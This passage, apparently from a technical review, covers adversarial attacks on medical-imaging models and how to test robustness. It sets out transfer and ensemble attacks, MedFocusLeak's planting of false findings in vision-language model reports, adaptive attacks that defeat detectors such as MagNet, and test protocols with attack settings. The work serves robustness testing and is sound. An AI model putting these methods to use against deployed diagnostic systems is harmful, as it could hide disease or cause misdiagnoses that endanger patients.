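Keeping the training data private did little to protect the fundus model once the attacker had guessed its architecture and pretraining. The randomly initialised fundus model resisted the attacks almost completely, but its AUC was only 0.61 before any attack, too low for clinical use. The attacks were much less effective on X-ray and lymph node images than on fundus images.

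Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems developed on private data are less susceptible to attack, other things being equal. The earlier table supports this for models trained from scratch, where separate data raised the AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 on fundus images and from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph nodes. Real private data would probably protect a little more than these experiments suggest, because both halves of the data came from the same public collection, with the same kinds of scanner and labelling. However, the experiments used FGSM and plain PGD, which are not designed to transfer between models, and an attacker could use methods that are.

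Bortsova and colleagues also write that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without the weights, because perturbations became visible before the attacks worked well. They observed this in models trained from random weights. The performance of their pretrained fundus models collapsed at a perturbation size they had chosen because it was subtle. This result is more relevant because developers commonly start from pretrained networks, and it is one reason they advise companies to disclose less about how they build their systems.

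### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who is unsure which architecture the target has can attack several surrogates together and follow the average of their gradients. In the linear example, suppose four surrogates each have a cosine of 0.4 with the target and otherwise have nothing in common. The parts that point towards the target add up, and the unrelated parts partly cancel. The cosine for k surrogates is

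$$\cos\theta_k=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.16+0.84/k}}$$

which is 0.66 for k = 4. The step needed to reach the target's boundary shrinks from 1.0 to 0.61. If the surrogates share the same peculiarities, for instance because they all learned from the same images, averaging helps less.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, appear at first to confirm this on clinical images. They tested seven attacks, none of them Carlini-Wagner, on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image. They used skin-lesion, retinal, tissue and chest X-ray images. Attacks through a single surrogate succeeded on about 81% of images, and an ensemble attack that combined the gradients of several networks succeeded on 92.3%.

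These rates do not measure how often an attack changed a diagnosis. The networks kept their ImageNet weights and were not trained on clinical images, so they had never learned to tell one skin lesion from another, and their outputs were not meaningful diagnoses to begin with. Curl and colleagues count an image as a success if the network misclassifies it after the attack, but a network without clinical training will misclassify many images even without an attack.

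The success rates also look suspicious because transfer between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 grey levels. This may be because many of the outputs were wrong before the attack, which is a simpler explanation than Curl and colleagues' conclusion that success has little to do with perturbation size. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, where the models had learned the task, raising the FGSM budget from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered the fundus AUC from 0.56 to 0.32.

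The ensemble attack may also have used the target's own gradients. It pools the gradients of all the surrogate networks in a family, the targets come from the same family, and the paper does not say that the target was left out of the pool. If the target was included, the attack was partly white-box, which would help explain why its success rate was almost the same with full access (93.4%) as without it. A fair test would fine-tune every network for the clinical task, leave the target out of the ensemble, and count only images that the target had classified correctly.

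### Segmentation of CT and MRI scans

Malik and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between six networks that outline organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. They trained all six from scratch on the same scans, so the attacker had the target's training data but used a different architecture and did not have the target's weights. The table shows results for attacks computed on one of these networks, a U-Net. Each cell gives the average fall in Dice score, in points out of 100, first for the U-Net and then for the other five networks.

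| Scans | FGSM | PGD | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 26.2 / 3.4 | 43.7 / 1.3 | 56.2 / 43.4 |
| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 29.9 / 6.4 | 47.7 / 2.9 | 55.9 / 49.1 |
| Heart MRI (ACDC) | 30.0 / 3.7 | 64.1 / 2.0 | 35.7 / 23.3 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 30.1 / 12.7 | 39.8 / 5.7 | 29.6 / 8.4 |

PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the surrogate, the network it attacked, but less to the other networks. Malik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that many small steps adapt the perturbation to details that only the surrogate has. The frequency attack described earlier transferred far better on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the tumour scans, FGSM transferred best, though no attack transferred strongly.

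Most of the frequency attack's effect came from low frequencies, which make up smooth changes over larger regions. These changes should also survive a hospital's resizing step better than a fine pattern would, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

The comparison favours the frequency attack in two ways. First, the attack has its own kind of budget, so its perturbations are not the same size as the others, although on three datasets its scans were closer to the originals on a neural measure of visual similarity. Second, the control was Gaussian noise, which changes each voxel independently and lowered the scores by only about 0.2 to 6 points. A random smooth pattern of the same strength as the frequency attack would be a better control, because a large smooth change might blur an organ's edge even if it isn't designed to fool the model.

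The weak results for FGSM and PGD may also understate the risk. The networks shared neither architecture nor starting weights, which was one of the harder cases for an attacker in Bortsova and colleagues' fundus experiments. Attacks could transfer better between two products fine-tuned from the same pretrained 3D network.

Malik and colleagues also tested the altered scans on SAM-Med3D, a segmentation model trained on large collections of medical volumes. FGSM and PGD hardly affected it, and the frequency attack hurt it less than the other networks. Malik and colleagues credit the model's broad training. But SAM-Med3D may also be less similar to the surrogates than the surrogates are to one another, in which case an attacker with a better-matched surrogate might do more damage.

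### Models that write about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so an attacker can aim for a plausible but wrong report instead of a wrong class. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) propose such an attack, MedFocusLeak. It doesn't need the target model's weights because it uses four public versions of CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common feature space, as surrogates.

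The attack first has a language model write a false but believable finding. It places this text on a blank image and optimises the text and image together to create a target image. Another program outlines the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects ten square patches outside it. Over 300 steps, it changes only these patches, by up to 16 grey levels, to move their CLIP features towards those of the target image. An additional loss term shifts the surrogate model's attention from the lesion to the background. The lesion's pixels stay unchanged, so a radiologist could still make the correct diagnosis from them.

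Ghosh and colleagues tested the attack, MedFocusLeak, on 1,000 images and six models. A language model scored the attack from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that contained a subtle diagnostic error and low scores for answers that got the type of scan wrong. MedFocusLeak scored 0.79 against InternVL and 0.75 against Qwen2.5-VL, both open general models, and 0.68 against a medical version of Llama. It scored about 0.46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed commercial model from 2025, and 0.39 against the medical model MedVLM-R1.

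Removing the attention term lowered the score against Qwen2.5-VL from 0.74 to 0.55 and against Gemini from 0.46 to 0.27, which is good evidence that the term helps. Reducing the budget to 4 grey levels lowered the two scores to 0.43 and 0.33. These scores do not measure the share of patients whose diagnosis changed. Vision-language models also make mistakes on unaltered scans, so anyone who uses this measure also needs the score for the clean images and, ideally, a clinician to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

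### If the tester can query the target

Transfer attacks can work without querying the target model. Query-based attacks send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to work out which changes help the attack. Mao and colleagues describe query-based attacks as more powerful, but consider transfer attacks harder to notice and say they need fewer resources.

The linear example, where "malignant" has a probability of 88%, shows why an attack can need many queries. If the slopes all have the same size, changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the probability by about 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to see if the product displays whole percentages. Changing every pixel by 0.02, up or down at random, typically moves it by about one point, so patterns that cover the whole image can give a query-based attack more information. A surrogate makes the search much shorter. If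 its gradient has a cosine of 0.4 with the target's, a step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's logit gap about 90 times as much as a random pattern of the same size typically changes it.

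## Does the attack still work when the defence is unknown?

A tester who has the classifier but knows only what kind of defence protects it can usually still make the attack work by building a copy of the defence and attacking the classifier and the copy together. If the tester doesn't suspect a defence, the outcome is harder to predict, because the standard Carlini-Wagner attack gets past some defences but not others.

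### Detectors and reformers

A detector scores how unusual each image is and rejects those that score above a threshold. Some detectors score the pixels, and others score the features inside the classifier, for example by their distance from the features of normal training images. Developers usually set the threshold by choosing a false positive rate, which is the share of clean images the detector may wrongly reject. Even a low rate can be a burden in a hospital. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of clean images and one image in 10,000 is adversarial, it raises about 300 false alarms for each real attack.

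A reformer cleans the image instead of rejecting it. The simplest kind blurs the image slightly. Meng and Chen's MagNet, described earlier, uses an autoencoder trained only on normal images. The autoencoder's output tends to resemble those images whatever the input, so this step should remove most of a small perturbation.

MagNet combines the detector and the reformer because they fail on perturbations of different sizes. The detector can flag an image that a large perturbation has moved far from normal data, and the reformer can remove a small perturbation. When Meng and Chen varied the confidence parameter κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the reformer did best at low κ and the detector at high κ. Both were weaker in between, but together they still handled more than 80% of the altered images.

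### The dispute over MagNet

Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of handwritten digits altered by the L2 attack and 93.7% of altered photographs. Without MagNet, both figures were zero. When Meng and Chen let the attack use the autoencoder's parameters as well, every altered image fooled the reformer. They concluded that the parameters had to stay secret, so they trained eight autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random. MagNet then correctly classified about 81% of images that an attacker had prepared against one of the eight.

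The 81% accuracy mostly reflects how often MagNet picked an autoencoder other than the one the attacker had used. The attack nearly always succeeded when MagNet picked the attacker's autoencoder, and the other seven gave the correct class about 92.5% of the time. Seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The protection therefore depended on adversarial examples transferring poorly between autoencoders, and the test made good transfer unlikely because the attack targeted a single autoencoder with κ = 0. Meng and Chen had removed the detectors, since the standard attack cannot handle them, and thought it unfair to use a high κ without them. That concern is reasonable, but it meant that they tested a grey-box claim with the kind of perturbation that transfers worst.

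Carlini and Wagner replied with an adaptive attack, which is an attack redesigned to defeat the particular defence in place. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of them among the defender's 16, and looked for one perturbation that would work against all 32. In general terms, an attack of this kind minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\sum_j f\big(R_j(x+\delta)\big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x+\delta)-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

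R_j is the tester's j-th copy of the reformer, D_j is the score from the j-th copy of the detector, and τ_j is that detector's threshold. The first two terms come from the standard attack, except that f measures the logit gap after the reformer has cleaned the image. The third term, weighted by d, is positive only while a detector would reject the image, so it moves the search towards images that the detectors accept as normal.

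The attack succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of photographs. Compared with attacks on the undefended classifier, the mean L2 norm of the perturbation rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on the digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on the photographs. Carlini and Wagner describe this as an increase of about 30%, but their figures give 37% and 50%. A norm of 0.45 spread evenly over one of these photographs still changes each colour value by only about two grey levels.

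A detector can catch every standard attack and still add little protection. In the earlier linear example, the gap is 2 logits and the gradient has length 5, so the standard attack needs a perturbation of 0.4. Suppose that normal images hardly vary in one direction and that a detector rejects any image that moves along it. If the gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, the detector catches the standard attack every time. An adaptive attack avoids that direction and uses the rest of the gradient, which has length 4 (5 times the square root of 1 − 0.36). It needs a perturbation of 0.5, which is only 25% larger.

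*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) returns to an attacker who does not know that MagNet exists. It uses the elastic-net attack, which adds the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At each step, the attack resets pixels that have changed only slightly to their original values, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. About 90% of the altered digits and 80% of the altered photographs got past MagNet, compared with at best 10% and 52% for the unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack.

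Lu and colleagues write that MagNet still works against the unmodified attack. Their figures support this for digits, but not for photographs, where half of the altered images got through. They could not reproduce Meng and Chen's results and had to train their own version of MagNet, which may be weaker than the original. The elastic-net attack also made larger changes. On photographs, its most successful setting had a mean L2 norm of 0.81, against 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner, so the L1 term may not deserve all the credit. (For digits, several of the printed L1 norms are smaller than the L2 norms, which is mathematically impossible, so the sizes there are unclear.)

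### Ten detectors and three adversaries

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that none withstood an attacker who knew its parameters. Five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Six of the ten were also much less effective than their developers had believed against a zero-knowledge adversary, who does not know there is a detector. One detector, which uses the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% of altered images and wrongly rejected 28% of clean ones.

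The table shows three of the detectors that did better, all tested on handwritten digits. The norms are mean L2 norms.

| Detector | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% detected | Attack succeeds on 98%; norm 5.3, against 5.1 with no defence | Attack succeeds on 100%; norm 2.26, against 2.05 with no defence |
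| Density of training features around the image | Detects the attack | Attack succeeds; norm unchanged from perfect knowledge | Attack succeeds; norm 3.81, against 2.05 with no defence |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random (dropout) | 75% detected | Attack succeeds on 98%; norm 4.23 | Attack succeeds on 98%; norm 3.68, against 2.05 with no defence |

Keeping the detector's parameters secret made little difference in the first two rows, because images made against a substitute also fooled the original.

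The density detector failed on photographs even when the attacker knew nothing about it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example looked more typical of its new class than the original image did of its own.

The dropout detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On photographs, it made the necessary perturbation about five times as large, though still invisible to people. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there, but a second attack, which averaged the objective over many random versions of the network, succeeded.

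Another detector worked on images of digits because it responded to changes in the border pixels. In these images, the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attack made them slightly brighter, but an attack can leave them unchanged. Medical images often have similar borders, such as the black surround of a retinal photograph, so a tester should check whether a detector still works when the attack cannot change the border.

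Blurring, an image-cleaning defence also among the ten, shows the same pattern. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours undid 80% of the minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbations. But a blur is a fixed calculation, so the attack can treat it as another layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the perturbations were no larger than without the blur.

### Why medical attacks are easy to detect and easy to hide

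Ma and colleagues detected altered medical images almost perfectly, but the attacks they tested made no attempt to avoid a detector. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) attributes this result to standard attacks pushing the classifier's features in a fixed direction until they lie far outside the normal range. The paper adds a term to the attack that keeps the features close to those of normal images, and the altered images then evade leading detectors.

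*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), a later version of the work, reports that attacks can move the features of medical images more easily than those of everyday photographs. This helps the detector only if the attacker does not try to evade it, because if a tiny perturbation can push the features far outside the normal range, a similar one can probably place them inside that range.

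### Five defences for medical images

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, attacked five published defences:

- MGM is a detector that fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features in the last hidden layer and flags images that fall outside it.
- GMM fits a separate distribution for each class and also trains the classifier on adversarial examples.
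- The ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, again with adversarial examples in the training set.
- The denoiser builds an autoencoder into the classifier.
- The RBF defence adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to inputs near a learned centre.

Only the attack on the denoiser was grey-box. The denoiser's developers had claimed protection against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues trained surrogates with the same type of defence and transferred the altered images to the target. For the other four attacks, they used the model and the defence directly. They kept the perturbations within the L-infinity budgets from the original papers and did not search for the smallest ones.

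The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give Dice scores for segmentation. For the two detectors, flagging an altered image counts as correct.

| Defence and images | Clean | No defence, original attack | Defence, original attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
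| Denoiser, chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| GMM, chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM, retinal OCT | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF, chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| RBF, brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin lesions | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The denoiser's result is the most relevant to grey-box testing. Without the target's weights, the attack still lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 3%.

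MGM's AUC for telling altered images from clean ones fell from 96.9% under the original attack to 0 under the adaptive one, so it rated every altered image as more normal than every clean image. A second threshold that flagged unusually normal scores would have detected the altered images, but an attacker who knew about it could aim for a typical score instead.

Levy and colleagues conclude that none of the five defences provides any security. This is fair for MGM, the ensemble and the denoiser. GMM kept some of its effect, since accuracy without it was zero even under the weaker attack. The RBF results are harder to interpret because the defence made the model worse under the original attack on chest X-rays, while on skin lesions the defended model scored higher under that attack than the clean baseline.

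The results in the last column also depend on the strength of the attacks, not only on knowledge of the defence. Against the RBF layers, for example, Levy and colleagues ran many small steps and kept the best result from several attacks, which would make any test stronger. Some of the drop therefore shows that the original tests were weak. Levy and colleagues also used different networks for the ensemble and the RBF defence because the published designs performed poorly on their data, so those results may not carry over exactly to the original systems.

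### A noise test for radiological images

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) present the most recent of these detectors and make the boldest claim, listing "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. The detector adds weak random noise to an image and measures how far the model's output moves. They reason that noise barely affects a clean image but disrupts a carefully computed perturbation, so the output for an altered image moves back towards the original class. The detector repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median shift exceeds a threshold. It needs no extra training.

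The detector was tested on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. On average, it caught 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. A separate analysis of one chest X-ray model also included failed attacks, and there the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked images. Missing an attack that fails to change the diagnosis does no harm, so the lower figure is not necessarily more informative.

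The paper describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as particularly difficult to detect, but does not test it or any attack designed to avoid the detector. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the class changed, which left the altered images close to the decision threshold, where the output is most sensitive to noise. In a linear model whose logit has a gradient of length 5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 typically shifts the logit by 0.15, whether or not someone has altered the image. This shift changes the probability by about four percentage points at the threshold, but by only about 0.3 points at a logit of 4, where the probability is 98%. The detector's output may therefore depend partly on how close an image is to the threshold, and not only on the perturbation.

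An obvious next test is a Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher κ, which pushes the image further past the threshold. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which proposes another detector based on the fragility of adversarial examples, acknowledges that a high κ could get past it, though with a larger perturbation. An earlier case suggests that a high κ might not be enough against a noise test.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) also measured how a model's output changes under noise, and reported 99% detection with about 1% false positives on everyday photographs. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) attacked this test using the Carlini-Wagner objective with κ = 50. The test still caught about 96% of the images at three of the four noise levels tried. However, this test uses the logits, which keep changing when the probability is close to 0 or 1, whereas the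 new detector uses the probability.

Hosseini and colleagues then averaged the attack's objective over noisy copies of the image. At one noise level, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 96.6% to 3.6%, but at the two higher levels it fell only to 58% and 78%. This partly supports Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's argument that attacks are hard to make resistant to noise. Hosseini and colleagues had more success when they made the logits resemble those of ordinary images, both with and without noise. The test then caught at most 2.2% of the altered images, even with a 5% false positive rate. A new detector they trained on these images caught 62.7% of them, but detection fell to 1.7% after they adapted the attack again.

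Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also defeated the test by Roth and colleagues, along with twelve other defences, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all thirteen papers proposing these defences had included adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak or had originally targeted a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

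Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska have shown that their detector recognises four standard attacks when the attacker does not know the detector is there. This is a useful first check because a detector that fails it can be discarded. However, an attacker may still be able to evade a detector that has passed only this check, using a perturbation no larger than they would need without a defence.

To support the stronger claim, the developers would first have to fix the noise level, the number of repetitions and the threshold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Testers would then add the detector's score to the attack objective, average over many samples of noise and try a range of κ values. An attack should count as successful only if it changes the diagnosis and the detector does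 not flag the image. The report should give the false positive rate and compare the perturbation sizes with and without the detector. If several competent teams failed, that would be good evidence that the detector is hard to evade, but only a mathematical proof could show that no adaptive attack can exist. If the developers later changed the noise level or the threshold, the testers would have to design a new attack.

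## How is a diagnostic model tested with these attacks?

The tester works on a copy of the deployed system, with the owner's permission and away from patient care, and measures how small a change to an image can cause a wrong diagnosis. The copy needs the product's weights, preprocessing, decision threshold and defences, because the result applies only to the version under test. A manufacturer can supply all of these, but a hospital or outside assessor may have only some of them and must list which ones in the test report.

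### Planning the test

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a pneumothorax product, the attacker might want to hide the disease and be able to change each pixel of an archived X-ray by up to 16 of its 4,096 grey levels, equivalent to one level in an 8-bit image. The attacker might know the model's architecture but not its weights, and be unable to query the product. Given this threat model, the tester would use diseased images, try to lower the model's score, and check that the perturbation survives every step between the archive and the model.

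Under the guidelines in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", a threat model can include a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it with queries. The weights of a diagnostic model don't meet the first condition. Replacing a leaked encryption key takes seconds, but a manufacturer whose weights leaked would have to retrain the model and validate it again. This is a good reason to test with full access even if nobody outside the company has the weights.

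The tester then fixes the decision threshold and the preprocessing before running any attack, since a threshold chosen afterwards could make the results look better or worse. If hospitals set their own thresholds, the test should cover the ones they use.

The tester then randomly picks images that the copy classifies correctly, ideally one per patient, from groups planned in advance. The groups should cover the disease, its severity, and characteristics such as age, sex and scanner type. Small groups give weak evidence. For example, if an attack fails on all 20 images from one scanner, the true success rate there could still be 14%. The report should also give the model's sensitivity and specificity on unaltered images, because a test that uses only correctly classified cases leaves out the errors the model already makes.

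Each attacked image also needs a control with the same perturbation shuffled, like the one Bortsova and colleagues used to separate the attack's effect from ordinary image damage. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation is better shuffled only within the body region, because the tanh formula hardly changes black pixels and most of the perturbation falls on tissue. Shuffling over the whole image would move much of it to the black border, where clipping removes every negative value and makes the control weaker than the attack.

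### Full access first, then less

The first run uses full access, and each later run takes away one more item of knowledge. Bortsova and colleagues similarly advise simulating several attack scenarios and several kinds of difference between target and surrogate. One possible sequence is:

| Run | What the tester knows | What the tester builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Nothing |
| 2 | Everything except the defence's parameters | Copies of the defence |
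| 3 | Architecture, starting weights, training data and type of defence | A surrogate trained in the same way |
| 4 | As in run 3, without the training data | A surrogate trained on public images |
| 5 | As in run 4, without the starting weights | A surrogate with other starting weights |
| 6 | The diagnostic task only | Several surrogates with other architectures |

If the images, the budget and the definition of success stay the same, the drop in attack success between runs measures how much the missing item helped the attacker. The order in which items are removed can affect these differences. In the fundus experiments described earlier, different starting weights hindered the attack more than a different architecture did, so a tester with enough time should also remove each item separately from run 3. Training each surrogate several times from different random seeds shows how much of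 a difference is due to chance.

After each run, the tester saves the altered images in their original format and sends them through the whole pipeline, including the archive, compression, windowing and resizing, to the final flag. The report should give the attack's success rate both at the model's input and after the pipeline. A large drop between the two may only mean that the search left out the pipeline steps, so the next round should include them. Rounding has no useful gradient, but Carlini and colleagues suggest a workaround called BPDA, which applies the rounding when running the network and skips it when computing the gradient.

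### Carlini-Wagner settings and software

A Carlini-Wagner result is hard to interpret without the settings below. The values are reasonable starting points for an L2 test, but some models will need more steps.

| Setting | What to report | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Norm, pixel scale and image size | L2, 0 to 1, 224 by 224 |
| Objective | Logit gap or distance from the threshold; direction of the error | Diseased to healthy |
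| κ | Every value tried | 0 with full access; several larger values for surrogates |
| Steps | Steps per round, learning rate, any early stopping | 1,000 steps at 0.01 |
| Search over c | First value and number of rounds | 0.001, nine rounds |
| Restarts | Number and size of random offsets | 10 |
| Rounding | Number of grey levels; success counted before or after rounding | After |
| Software | Name, version and changed defaults | |

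Restarting the attack from a random point near the image can reduce the necessary perturbation by about 10%, according to Carlini and colleagues. They say a tester need not do this every time, but should check at least once that restarting does not change the result much.

Several open-source libraries include the attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, works with several machine-learning frameworks. Foolbox and Torchattacks are smaller alternatives. CleverHans has changed little since 2021. A tester should check when a library's latest release came out and whether it supports the model's framework.

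These libraries have very different default settings. Foolbox allows nine rounds of 10,000 steps, ART runs up to ten rounds of 10 steps, and Torchattacks runs 50 steps with c fixed at 1. A tester using ART's defaults therefore takes about 100 steps per image, while one using Foolbox's could take 90,000, and both would report the result as "Carlini-Wagner".

### PGD and AutoAttack

Testers use PGD to measure how many of a model's diagnoses an attack can change when the perturbation is limited to a fixed size. PGD is quick and simple, but its result depends on the step size and the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose either. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a diagnosis as changed if any of them succeeds.

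The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget, so with ε = 0.02 the first step is 0.04. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

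$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

Here y is the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the earlier skin-lesion example, with logits of 3 for malignant, 1 for benign and −2 for artefact, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 + 2) = −0.4. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss is still −0.4, so large logits cannot mask its gradient the way they do with cross-entropy.

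The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation, as Carlini-Wagner does. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that push the model toward a wrong answer. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with published defences against attacks on images of digits and everyday photographs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which had been obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

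The choice of loss function can greatly change the measured accuracy. One of the 49 models had 89% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the DLR attack. The Carlini-Wagner logit gap also avoids most such failures of the cross-entropy attack. Combined with the automatic step size, it left an average accuracy of 49.5% across the L-infinity models, compared with 48.5% for DLR and 54.0% for cross-entropy.

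The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, so it does not work for the many diagnostic models that have only two classes. AutoAttack's standard version of the loss targets one wrong class at a time and also uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes. For a model that separates "pneumothorax" from "no finding", the tester can replace DLR with the logit gap and keep the other three attacks. A model that reports many findings needs a separate attack objective for each finding. The report should then list the attacks that ran, because "AutoAttack" alone would be misleading.

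| | Carlini-Wagner L2 | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Smallest perturbation found for each image | Success rate at one budget | Success rate at one budget, over four attacks |
| Typical work per image | 90,000 gradient steps with the settings above (9,000 for each of 10 starts); 200,000 in the original | 1,000 gradient steps (100 steps, 10 restarts) | About 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries |
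| Curve over many budgets | One run gives all of it | One run per budget | One run per budget |
| Main weakness | Slow; sensitive to steps and search over c | Sensitive to step size and loss | Fixed attacks; needs changes for models with few classes or many findings |

AutoAttack is the usual benchmark for classifiers with a fixed L2 or L-infinity budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it, as described in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on models for five kinds of medical image. Ordinary models had at most 0.04% accuracy, while models with adversarial training had between 57% and 74%. The images were only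 32 by 32 pixels, so these percentages do not apply to full-size X-rays.

Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimal test. A model with a defence also needs an adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues usually had to revise theirs several times, learning from each failed attempt. A sensible combination for a clinical product is to run AutoAttack, adapted to the model's outputs, at the budget set in the threat model, and to use a Carlini-Wagner or newer minimum-norm attack to find which images are closest to failing.

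### Signs of a broken attack

A weak attack makes a model look robust, so a low success rate is a reason to check the attack itself. The table is based mainly on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| PGD does worse than FGSM at the same budget | Bad step size, a coding error or gradient masking |
| Success falls as the budget grows | The search misses examples that it found, or could have found, at a smaller budget |
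| An attack with no distance limit succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | Too few steps, a poor search over c or an unsuitable objective |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The search had not finished |
| Square Attack or random noise overturns images that gradient attacks miss | Gradient masking |
| Images made on a surrogate work better than an attack with full access | Gradient masking or a badly designed attack |
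| The model beats guessing at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale | The attack is broken, since this budget can turn every image into the same flat grey |

The chest X-ray tests by Ghamizi and colleagues and the CT tests by Balli and colleagues each showed one of these signs.

The PGD baseline in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* was probably too weak. PGD lowered the AUC of a ResNet that detects atelectasis by only 0.011, from 0.756 to 0.745, while FGSM lowered it to 0.733. The FGSM perturbations were more conspicuous, so the budgets may have differed, but the PGD perturbations were visible too. An attack with full access to the model normally does far more damage with changes nobody can see.

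Testers can also check the attack by measuring the L2 distance from each diseased image to the nearest healthy image in the dataset that the model classifies correctly. Replacing the first image with the second would change the model's answer, so the smallest perturbation that changes it cannot be larger than this distance. If the attack returns a larger one, its search has failed to find the smallest.

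The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on everyday photographs, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues mention one case that took a million. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. For a product that displays only a flag, they recommend a hard-label attack such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

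### From successes to a failure rate

Suppose a tester attacks 200 correctly classified X-rays, 100 with pneumothorax and 100 without. An L2 version of PGD changes the model's diagnosis on 40 of them. Carlini-Wagner, counted at the same L2 budget, changes it on 38, including 32 that PGD also changed. The tester should report the combined total of 46 images, or 23%, because an attacker needs only one attack to work on a given image. Reporting the attacks separately would give 20% and 19%, both too low.

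The success rate is 46/200, or 23%. A different random sample of 200 images would give a slightly different figure, and the Wilson interval estimates how different it might be:

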